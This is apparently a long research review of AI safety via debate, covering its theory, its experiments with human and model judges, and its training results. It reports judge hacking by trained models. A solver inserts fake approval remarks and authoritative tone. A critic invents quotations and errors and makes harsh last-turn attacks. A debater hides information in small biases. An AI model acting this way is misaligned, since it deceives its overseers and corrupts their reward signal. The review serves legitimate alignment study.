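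Suppose a claim is correct if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding a mistake. If Alice says only 50 do, a single mistake would reverse the majority, so Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive.

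If each paper's support depends on another argument of this kind, and so on for three levels, Bob's chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom is about 1 in 64. Running the debate 200 times would catch a lie about 96% of the time, whereas an exhaustive search would mean checking almost a million claims. In this debate, honesty is each player's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other player does. Prover-estimator debate guarantees only that for each dishonest Alice, some Bob can answer her, on average over many questions.

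The same paper proves that no set of rules can do much better if the only way to learn about human judgment is to ask for it. Finding a false claim then takes a number of queries roughly proportional to ρ raised to the power of the number of levels. For a one-level argument that needs all of its 100 steps, this means about 100 queries. Bob can make these queries by predicting human judgments, as in doubly-efficient debate. The result turns Barnes and Christiano's informal conclusion into a theorem and suggests that further progress will require knowing more about how people's judgments relate to one another.

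The judge, by contrast, may need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures effort by the number of bits, or yes-or-no values, that the judge has to inspect. Suppose Alice records the result of each step in a calculation with a million steps, and Bob gives the number of a faulty one. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob means and three more to check it. The paper proves that for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the question's length.

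The result assumes players with unlimited computing power, who can always find the error, so obfuscated arguments don't arise. Checking three bits is also much easier than deciding whether a study's methods are sound. The paper leaves open whether debates between real language models need so few checks.

A debate can reach the right verdict and still have a harmful side effect. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a player usually has many honest ways to win. For instance, a model defending one medical treatment over another could choose true statements that also make a certain manufacturer look good.

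Holland and colleagues give a mathematical example using doubly-efficient debate with probabilities, where Alice's estimates need only be accurate to within a margin. She can push each estimate slightly up or down to pass on information about something unrelated. Halving the push cuts the information in each round to about a quarter, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so Alice can convey a lot in a long debate and still win. As a partial remedy, they have the cross-examiner look for small deviations that persist over several rounds. This limits the specific trick they studied but gives the judge more work.

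These guarantees don't ensure that training will find the honest strategy, and in some of Lechner and colleagues' examples, competing players never find it. After each debate, the players see the judge's verdict but never the correct answer.

### Errors that a debater can aim for

Most of the theory assumes that the judge's answers are right, or at least right on average. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) describes the judge as a function that assigns probabilities to possible answers. Asking the judge more often averages out random errors, but if people are consistently wrong about some kind of question, it only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

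A debater who benefits from a judge's errors will look for them. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that debaters can steer a dispute towards the judge's blind spots. He proposes a jury as a partial remedy, which works only if the jurors' errors are fairly independent. If 11 jurors judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. But if a debater finds an argument that misleads them all in the same way and cuts each juror's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only about 25% of the time, which is worse than a single juror.

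*Confirmation bias* (2025) names two likely blind spots: automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Careful reasoning may not protect judges from these biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates containing arguments designed to exploit such biases, and some explained their decisions. Those who relied on concrete, physical details tended to be more accurate, but no type of reasoning kept the biases from affecting verdicts. The groups were small, so the evidence on accuracy is weak.

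*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) states a more hopeful result in its title. If it holds up, developers can't assume that a weak model is a good substitute for a human judge in experiments or in training.

### What else would have to be true?

Even perfect debate rules would be only part of the case for trusting a model. Buhl and colleagues divide that case into four claims, some much better supported than others.

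| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| **The model has become good at debate** | Developers can measure how often it wins, but can't yet guarantee that training has explored the strongest arguments |
| **A model that is good at debate is mostly honest** | Proofs cover stable arguments and reliable judges; the physics trials and the work on bias give reasons for doubt elsewhere |
| **The model won't become much less honest in use** | Continued training is a proposed safeguard, not an established one |
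| **The setting can tolerate some errors** | This depends on where the developer uses the model, and no debate result can establish it |

The first claim is hard to establish because a model might avoid certain winning arguments during training. According to *Can we trust the judge?*, Buhl and colleagues suggest holding Alice fixed while training Bob to find weaknesses in her answers. This could expose arguments that ordinary self-play misses, but if Bob finds nothing, it might be because he didn't search hard enough.

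The last two claims depend on each other. Buhl and colleagues propose to keep training the model with debate while people use it, so that new kinds of questions don't gradually make it dishonest. This training corrects the model after it has made mistakes, which is acceptable only if a few mistakes can't do serious damage. Their argument therefore applies only to low-stakes uses, and not to a model that could cause a catastrophe with a single dishonest answer before the next round of training.

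## Does debate help a weaker judge find the right answer?

Most debate experiments use people or already trained language models and tell them which answer to defend, so they mainly test whether a judge who can't answer a question alone gets it right more often after reading two opposing arguments. Results range from a gain of 28 percentage points to a loss of 25. Much of this spread depends on how researchers put the judge at a disadvantage and what they compared debate with.

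### A judge who knows less

To score a judge, researchers need to know the right answer, but the judge mustn't be able to find it easily. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an approach that became known as sandwiching, in which a model's ability at a task falls between that of the non-experts who use it and that of the experts who check the results. If the non-experts come close to expert performance with the model's help, the method of supervision is working.

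In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried the simplest possible method, letting people chat with an unreliable model. The people did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did without it. Nobody argued the other side, so the result is little evidence about debate, but it showed that researchers could study scalable oversight with the models available at the time.

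Debate experiments usually check the judge's answers against an answer key instead of relying on experts. To weaken the judge, researchers hide a text that the debaters can read, use a less capable model, or recruit people who don't know the subject. Hiding a text is the easiest method to control, but it doesn't closely match the real problem. A judge who hasn't read a story can still understand any sentence quoted from it, while someone overseeing a very capable AI might have every relevant document and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

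### Why consultancy is easy to beat

A judge might do better after a debate just because an expert has explained the material. To measure what the opponent adds, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. They randomly assign the consultant to defend the right answer or the wrong one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed this baseline as a worst case of RLHF, where people can't tell true answers from false ones and reward whatever sounds true.

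Assigning the consultant's answer by coin toss sets a low baseline, because a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that their consultant's own answer was right for 84% of the text-only questions with no hidden text. In open consultancy, where the consultant argues for its own answer, a judge who always believed it would have scored 84% on those questions without doing any oversight. Open consultancy is fairer to today's models, but a gullible judge can score well in it.

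Debate can also be compared with double consultancy, in which two consultants argue for opposite answers without replying to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) points out that if each consultant speaks only once, the judge reads exactly what a one-turn debate would provide. Comparing double consultancy with a longer debate shows whether the replies add anything to hearing both sides. The most basic comparison is with the judge answering alone, and debate sometimes does no better than that even when it beats consultancy.

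### Stories the judge hasn't read

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of difficult reading-comprehension questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to each question and support them with up to three short quotations. Online workers then had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the answers. The quotations made the workers more accurate, but the arguments didn't.

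Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, tested whether the arguments had failed because neither side replied to the other. They added counter-arguments, selected the better judges from a trial, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Judges who saw the story and the quotations were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance.

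Michael and colleagues then hid the story completely from the judge, who saw only what the debaters wrote and quoted. Their 19 participants, mostly from New York University's debate team, played all the roles. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also only 68% as long as consultancies.

The judges' access to the story partly explains why these results differ. In both experiments by Parrish and colleagues, judges could search the story themselves and had useful quotations to guide them, so the arguments added little. Most judges in the later experiment started at close to 50% accuracy and could learn what happened in the story only from the arguments.

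The same experiment shows how much the comparison depends on how well the consultant lies. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time, and judges were less accurate when it defended the right answer than the wrong one. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges scored 78% in debates and 80% in consultancies, so the advantage of debate disappeared. Michael and colleagues thought that debate might become more useful as models got better at deception.

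A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got much better results with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each speech, and a model chose the most persuasive one. The judges again couldn't see the story.

| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Language model** | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| **Person** | 60% | 78% | 88% |

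A model that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about three-fifths of the gap between the uninformed model and the informed one. Choosing more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Irving and colleagues had hoped for this result when they guessed that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

But these debaters had unusually good evidence. A program checked every quotation against the story and marked the genuine ones, and the judge was told to trust only those. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without such a tool, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) pointed out another limit of the task. If a debate goes on long enough, the debaters end up quoting the whole story, and the judge can read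 that and ignore the arguments. The human debates were far from that point, revealing an average of 3.5% of the text.

### When nothing is hidden

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when the judge sees everything the debaters see. They used nine sets of questions, three with a text hidden from the judge and six without, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judge was either the same model or one of three weaker ones.

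When the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, debate beat answering alone for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. Giving the judge the text worked better than debate for every judge, including Gemma. On text-only questions without a hidden text, debate had almost no benefit. GPT-3.5 gained a little, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change, and Gemma and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better answering alone. Debate still beat consultancy on every type of task, so comparing it only with consultancy would have made it look successful.

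Kenton and colleagues also looked separately at cases in which the debater or consultant argued for its own preferred answer. When that answer was wrong, judges usually accepted it from a consultant but rejected it much more often in a debate. When it was right, they were somewhat less likely to accept it in a debate. Since the preferred answer was usually right, judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy on tasks with a hidden text. A developer who wants to avoid rewarding errors might still prefer debate.

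### How large a gap can debate bridge?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how a judge's success changes with the difference in ability between judge and debaters. They measured general ability by Chatbot Arena scores, which are chess-style Elo ratings computed from people's comparisons of chatbots' answers. A model with a 400-point lead should win about ten comparisons in eleven. They then had more than a dozen models judge and debate in every combination, and rated each model separately as a judge and as a debater.

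On three of the four sets of questions, models with higher general ratings were better judges, but they were no better at getting a judge to choose the wrong answer. This is plausible because the same model argued both sides, and a stronger model improves both the honest and the dishonest case. On the fourth set, general ability made little difference in either role.

From these trends, Engels and colleagues estimated how often a chain of oversight would succeed, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Across a 400-point gap, debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, compared with between 9% and 14% for three other oversight games, such as finding a backdoor hidden in a program. This comparison makes debate look better than it is, because a judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. The 400-point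 gap is also larger than any in the data, since the models' general ratings ran only from 1103 to 1377. Each set contained only 20 questions. The experiment supports using the best available judge, but it gives no reason to think that debate works when the judge is much weaker than the debaters.

### A critic who knows better than the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found large gains from debate without hiding any information from the judge. They used 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver has to work out a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend a side it disbelieved. The gains were measured against open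 consultancy, in which the proposer explained its solution without a critic.

They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything gets 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 41%. The table shows how much debate changed this score. The last column shows the share of the judge's correct verdicts that included its own check of the solution, first for consultancy and then for debate.

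| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Change with debate | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B** | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash** | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| **Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5** | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| **gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B** | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
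| **Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B** | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The last two changes are small enough to have occurred by chance. The first is partly due to the wording of the judge's instructions, and it fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

Whether the judge benefited depended on whether the critic was better at recognising a wrong solution than a judge that saw the solution without commentary. The critic was better in the three successful pairs, and there was almost no difference in the other two. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain who benefited, since it was 9 points for the first Qwen pair, which gained, and 13 for the second, which didn't. The unsuccessful judges also did much less checking when they had a critique, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion without working through it.

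Elasky and colleagues therefore propose that the critic must know something the judge doesn't, and that the judge must check what the critic says. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The successful pairs also contained the most capable models.

Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the successful pairs, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, and the rate at which they rejected correct ones changed little. This would be useful in training, where rewarding bad reasoning does more harm than withholding a reward from a correct solution.

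Judges who saw only the critic's opening statement did as well as those who read the full debate, and the two groups gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues had also found no clear difference between one round of debate and three. With these tasks and models, the benefit came from a critic's second opinion rather than from the extra turns that, in the theory of debate, let a limited judge settle harder questions. For the first Qwen pair, adding a second consultant who argued for its own solution didn't match the gain from debate.

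### Judges who already have an opinion

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can change a mistaken judge's mind. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, and wrote pairs of statements about them, one true and one false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

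The experiment collected 507 decisions from people in five conditions. The main result comes from only one condition, in which a single judge answered a question, read a debate, and answered the question again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92). In the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The rise is statistically significant, but the debate group happened to start below the 50% expected from random guessing, and people who guess twice tend to drift back towards 50%. The group's final score of 57.6% isn't clearly above chance for a group of this size, nor clearly above the consultancy group's final score. The results were more encouraging in another condition, where people read a debate before discussing it with others and improved from 52.0% to 63.0%. That group began near chance, so drift can't explain its gain, but the gain wasn't significant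 after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

Discussion after the debate didn't help, but voting did. The accuracy of people's majority vote rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and giving more weight to confident judges raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%. This modestly supports Voudouris's proposal to use juries. Panels of seven language models were no more accurate than panels of three.

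Single model judges gave mixed results. These figures are for models to which the researchers had given no particular belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| **GPT-4o** | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| **Gemma 3 4B** | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are statistically significant. Most of these models could already answer correctly without debate, so debate could fix few wrong answers, while a persuasive opponent could change many right answers to wrong ones.

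The researchers also used instructions to give models false beliefs. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. It is hard to tell what these results show about belief, because the instructions told each model both to answer from its assigned point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave it strong reasons. Some models may have given more weight to the first request.

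### Why do the results disagree?

Hidden information explains the early results well. Debate worked when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't read, and did little when the judge could see everything. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Elasky and colleagues found gains of up to 15.7 points with nothing hidden. Debate may have helped in both settings because the judge could check the decisive evidence. A mark showed the judge which quotations were genuine, and a critic of a program could name an input on which it failed. The judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment could rely only on their own knowledge and what the debaters told them.

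The difference in skill between critic and judge may also explain several of the other results. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment without hidden text, debate didn't help when the judge was the same model as the debaters. It didn't help Gemma 7B either, perhaps because that model was too weak to use the arguments, and Gemma 3 4B did badly in 2026. This suggests that debate works best when the critic is moderately more skilled than the judge, so that the judge has something to learn and can follow the arguments. But nobody measured whether the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors in those experiments, so the explanation comes from five pairs of models and fits the other results only roughly.

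The evidence conflicts on whether judges should check claims for themselves. The successful judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiment nearly always did. Kenton and colleagues found that asking judges to reason step by step before answering made no difference or made them less accurate, and they suspected that weak judges were replacing good arguments with worse ones of their own. Both findings could be right if checking helps only judges who are good enough at it.

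People and models may also differ as judges. Khan and colleagues and Carro and colleagues both found that people judged more accurately with an AI debate than without one, although Michael and colleagues found that AI debates helped people no more than AI consultancies did. Results for model judges were more mixed. But the people in Carro and colleagues' study knew much less about the topics than most of the models did. A model that knew as little might have gained as much from debate, so the difference may be due to knowledge rather than judging ability.

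One experiment could separate these explanations. It would give people and models the same questions, show the source material to half of them, and record how each judge and each critic performs alone. It would then compare open consultancy, a single critique and a full debate. In some cases the critic would have to be a skilled liar. The successful judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiment scored within 3 points of the critic, which is fine when the critic gives an honest opinion. If the critic tries to mislead, a judge who relies on a single critique should do badly, and the proposer's reply becomes the judge's main protection. Rebuttals added nothing in tests with finished models, but those models had been trained to be honest and may have been poor liars.

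## What happens when models are trained to win debates?

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, so testing the proposal requires finding out whether extended training to win debates makes a model more honest or only more persuasive. Experiments that use existing models without training them to debate can't show this.

Irving and colleagues hoped that both players would learn to tell the truth as convincingly as they could, that self-play would converge instead of cycling, and that the trained model would be about as capable as one trained without safety measures. Researchers now have some evidence on all three, most of it from 2026.

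### Practice at defending an assigned answer

Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael of New York University reported the first clear gain from debate training, after an attempt the year before had produced no significant improvement. For their paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, they trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to debate questions about the QuALITY stories, which the judge couldn't read. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had adjusted to match people's verdicts in earlier debates.

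At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. The researchers played out the rest of the debate from each speech and recorded the judge's final confidence in that side, *r*₁ or *r*₂. They then trained the model to prefer the first speech with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂))). If the first speech leaves the judge 70% confident and the second 50%, this probability is 80%. If both leave the judge equally confident, it is 50%.

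By the end of this training, the model won 67% of its debates against other saved versions of itself, up from 31%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants trained in the same way also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate.

After training, debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. The debaters' new skills also worked on GPT-4o, a judge they had never trained against, but the consultants' skills worked much less well on it. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an opponent makes tricks less rewarding, because an unsupported claim looks worse beside a well-supported one.

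Rebuttals appeared to make little difference. Averaged over training, the judge was right in 77% of debates and 75% of double consultancies, where the judge sees both sides but neither replies to the other. In single consultancies, the figure was 68%. Most of debate's advantage over single consultancy therefore came from showing the judge both sides.

The researchers assigned each player an answer, which was wrong half the time. The experiment could therefore test whether better debaters help a judge, but not whether a model that chooses its own answer learns to choose the true one.

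### Selecting answers instead of training

The research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a way to predict, using little compute, where debate training would lead when the model can choose. It used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes many answers and the researchers keep the one that does best in the game. This doesn't change the model, but the selected answers show which kinds of answers do well in the game.

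For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This came to more than 50,000 texts and cost about $500 per question. The judge, usually the weaker model Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that each solution was right.

Suppose the judge scores a wrong solution at 90% and a right one at 80% when it reads them without critiques. Choosing the solution with the higher score then gives the wrong one. If the most damaging critiques lower the wrong solution's score to 20% and the right one's to 70%, the same rule gives the right one.

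On programming problems, selecting solutions for the judge's approval alone made them less accurate. Adding a critic prevented this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, selection improved accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. On proofs written for the proof checker Lean, rebuttals made the selected answers worse.

The critic's skill at winning made almost no difference. Picking the most damaging of ten critiques was barely better than using the critic's ordinary output. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques gave a large improvement, and picking the harshest usually added little more. If real training works the same way, a developer could train only the solver and drop the self-play that the 2018 proposal was built on.

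The main experiment had only 28 questions, and Arcadia couldn't rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic. Selection is also much weaker than training, which can teach a model tricks it would almost never produce by chance and make it use them on every question.

One of Arcadia's examples shows that a critique can win with a wrong answer. A program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a branching network. For a centre with one neighbour on each side, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also arrived at 6, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. When a strong critique said the answer was 4, the judge's estimate fell to zero. The program and the strong critique were both wrong. The correct answer is 5, because the first step reaches one neighbour and getting to the other takes four more on average.

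### A weaker judge and a stronger model

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran the fullest test so far at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems like those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The same model learned both roles in the game:

1. Alice reasons privately, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
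2. Bob reads the solution, reasons privately, then writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. The judge does this eight times. Alice's reward, *r*, is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − *r*.

If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that was not trained during the experiment. On its own, it solved 66.7% of the held-out validation problems. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run the judge was weaker than the model it supervised.

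The team compared debate with a baseline of ordinary RLAIF, in which Alice faced the same judge without Bob. They also trained a third version with RLVR as a rough upper limit, basing Alice's reward on whether her final answer matched the known one. In the other two versions, the team used the known answers only to measure progress.

After training, a developer would keep only Alice's first response. In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case he can. They accept that he may lie, as long as this makes Alice's answers correct. This is a retreat from the 2018 hope that both players would be honest.

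### How Alice fooled the judge

In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. This is judge hacking, a form of reward hacking that exploits the judge's systematic errors. Most often, she wrote comments into her solution as if the judge or Bob had already approved it. About 90% of solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did at 60%. She also used unjustified shortcuts, wrote in a very authoritative tone and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's visible evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

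In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime. In how many orders might the remaining letters be typed after lunch? Alice answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of letters 1 to 7 are still waiting. She assumed that letter 9 always comes next, but it might already have been typed or might arrive after some of the others have been typed, so the correct answer is 704. The judge accepted her solution, which included the remark "Bob can't find flaws" even though this version had no Bob.

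Such tricks transfer easily between problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, hacking began sooner. They suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each problem.

To measure hacking, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares the judge's verdicts with the known answers. Let *TP* and *FN* be the numbers of right solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and *FP* and *TN* the numbers of wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. Then:

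MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The table uses invented numbers for 100 solutions, 70 of them correct.

| | Before hacking | After hacking |
|---|---|---|
| **Right solutions accepted** | 63 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| **Wrong solutions accepted** | 10 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
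| **Alice's average reward** | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| **MCC** | 0.58 | 0.29 |

Alice's reward rises a great deal here, but she solves no more problems than before. The MCC also falls if Bob persuades the judge to reject correct solutions, so it can detect hacking by either player.

### What debate changed

With Bob in the game, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer than in the baseline. Alice's accuracy rose more slowly, but it reached a higher peak and stayed near it.

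| | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Single-player baseline** | 72.6% |
| **Debate** | 74.7% |
| **RLVR** | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap between the baseline and training on known answers (RLVR). The gain was only 2.1 points, and the percentage is uncertain. If debate's true peak were 73.7%, the lower end of the team's 95% interval, the share would be 23%. The team pooled three baseline runs and four debate runs with slightly different settings, but had only one RLVR run. It calculated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was higher than the baseline's, but acknowledged that this figure is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

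The stability matters more than peak performance. Comparing peaks makes the baseline look better than it would in practice, because the team needed the known answers to find when each run performed best. A developer without those answers would see the baseline's reward climbing and keep training while the model got worse.

Bob's better critiques were specific. In one problem, Alice's minimum depended on an equation having three positive solutions. Bob correctly pointed out, in fewer than 100 words, that the equation had only one at the value she had chosen, and the judge ruled against her.

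The team also tried two ways to protect the judge without adding a critic. Asking it to pick the better of two solutions sped up hacking. Making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy, and hacking eventually became worse than in the baseline.

### Keeping the game balanced

Debate didn't work at first. Bob's critiques grew longer, and because the judge tended to believe longer arguments, he won on almost every problem and accuracy collapsed. The team solved this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and subtracting from Bob's reward when he went over. His private reasoning had no length limit. All three limits gave similar results. Kenton and colleagues think hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless something restricts the players.

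With a word limit, Bob may not have room to explain a subtle error. A single wrong step in a competition problem can often be explained in 100 words, but a flaw in a long safety argument might take more.

Training was also more stable at a quarter of the baseline learning rate, which made each update smaller. The team looked for cycles by matching players against slightly earlier and later versions of their opponents. Alice improved for about the first 40% of training and Bob for about the first 25%, and the results were fairly steady after that. This is encouraging evidence that self-play settles down, although comparing neighbouring versions could miss a slow cycle.

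In preliminary runs, a finished model that played Bob without further training did no better than the baseline, and the team concluded that Bob has to learn alongside Alice. Arcadia Alignment, however, had found almost no benefit from a better critic. Both results could be right, since Alice may learn to get around a fixed critic over a long run, as she does a fixed judge, while choosing among 50 solutions gives her little chance to do so. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

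### A judge that can't solve the problems

The judge in the main experiment could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, so it didn't depend entirely on the debate. To make it rely more on the debate, the team took away its private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The team also added a version in which Alice replies to Bob before the judge votes.

The weakened judge held up worst when Alice argued alone, better when Bob argued against her, and best when she could also reply to him. Alice's accuracy followed the same order. With the reply, her accuracy under the weakened judge nearly matched her accuracy without it under the normal judge. The normal judge gained nothing from the extra round, probably because its performance was already stable. The weakened judge's results support back-and-forth debate more than the earlier experiments with finished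 models did, since Elasky and colleagues and others found there that extra turns added nothing.

The exchange itself was less impressive, because Bob relied mainly on bluffs against the weakened judge. He invented quotations from Alice's solution or claimed that she had misread the question, often in bold type or capital letters. Alice answered in the same style and accused him of errors. For unclear reasons, the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics after reading her reply.

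### Why Bob bluffs

The payoffs explain much of Bob's behaviour. When Alice is wrong, he can earn his reward by finding her mistake, but when she is right, he earns something only if the judge makes a mistake. Even one vote out of eight earns him 0.125, while admitting that the solution is correct earns him nothing if the judge believes him. Once Alice solves three-quarters of the problems, a misleading critique is the only way for Bob to earn anything in three-quarters of his games.

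The instructions he was given made no lasting difference. The usual prompt called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions, which he often did early in training but rarely by the end. Another prompt, which told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice, led to the same behaviour. Besides pointing out steps that Alice had really skipped, he learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles occasionally won him a vote or two but seldom a majority.

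The team separately tested whether Bob could do better by helping the judge. They used the known answers to train him against fixed solutions, and he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When his reward instead depended on convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent for him to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely. Either problem would limit how much an honest critic can achieve, however good it is at mathematics.

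The reward also overrode worse instructions. In another test, the prompt told Alice to solve each problem privately and then present a convincing wrong answer. At first she obeyed, though she sometimes wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it. Later she ignored the instruction and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as usual.

This happened in the baseline as well as in debate, so it is little evidence about debate in particular. Debate's advantage was again that the judge remained harder to hack. With the weakened judge, the team also told Bob to argue for the wrong verdict. Bob invented arithmetic errors throughout training and the judge often accepted them, yet Alice's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debate. Misalignment induced by a prompt is mild, though. A model with a deceptive goal from earlier training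 might not lose it so easily, and nobody has tried debate training on such a model.

### When the critic beat the judge

A smaller experiment from about the same time, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, had a more troubling result. Researchers trained the model Qwen3-30B-A3B to propose and criticise solutions to mathematics problems. With a weak judge, debate made the proposer more accurate than a single-player baseline. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In the four-turn version, the critic sometimes began by agreeing with the solution, then called it wrong in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

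| | Gemini experiment | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge** | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Qwen model |
| **Problems** | Competition style, with clear room to improve | Harder questions from the MATH collection, which the model had largely mastered |
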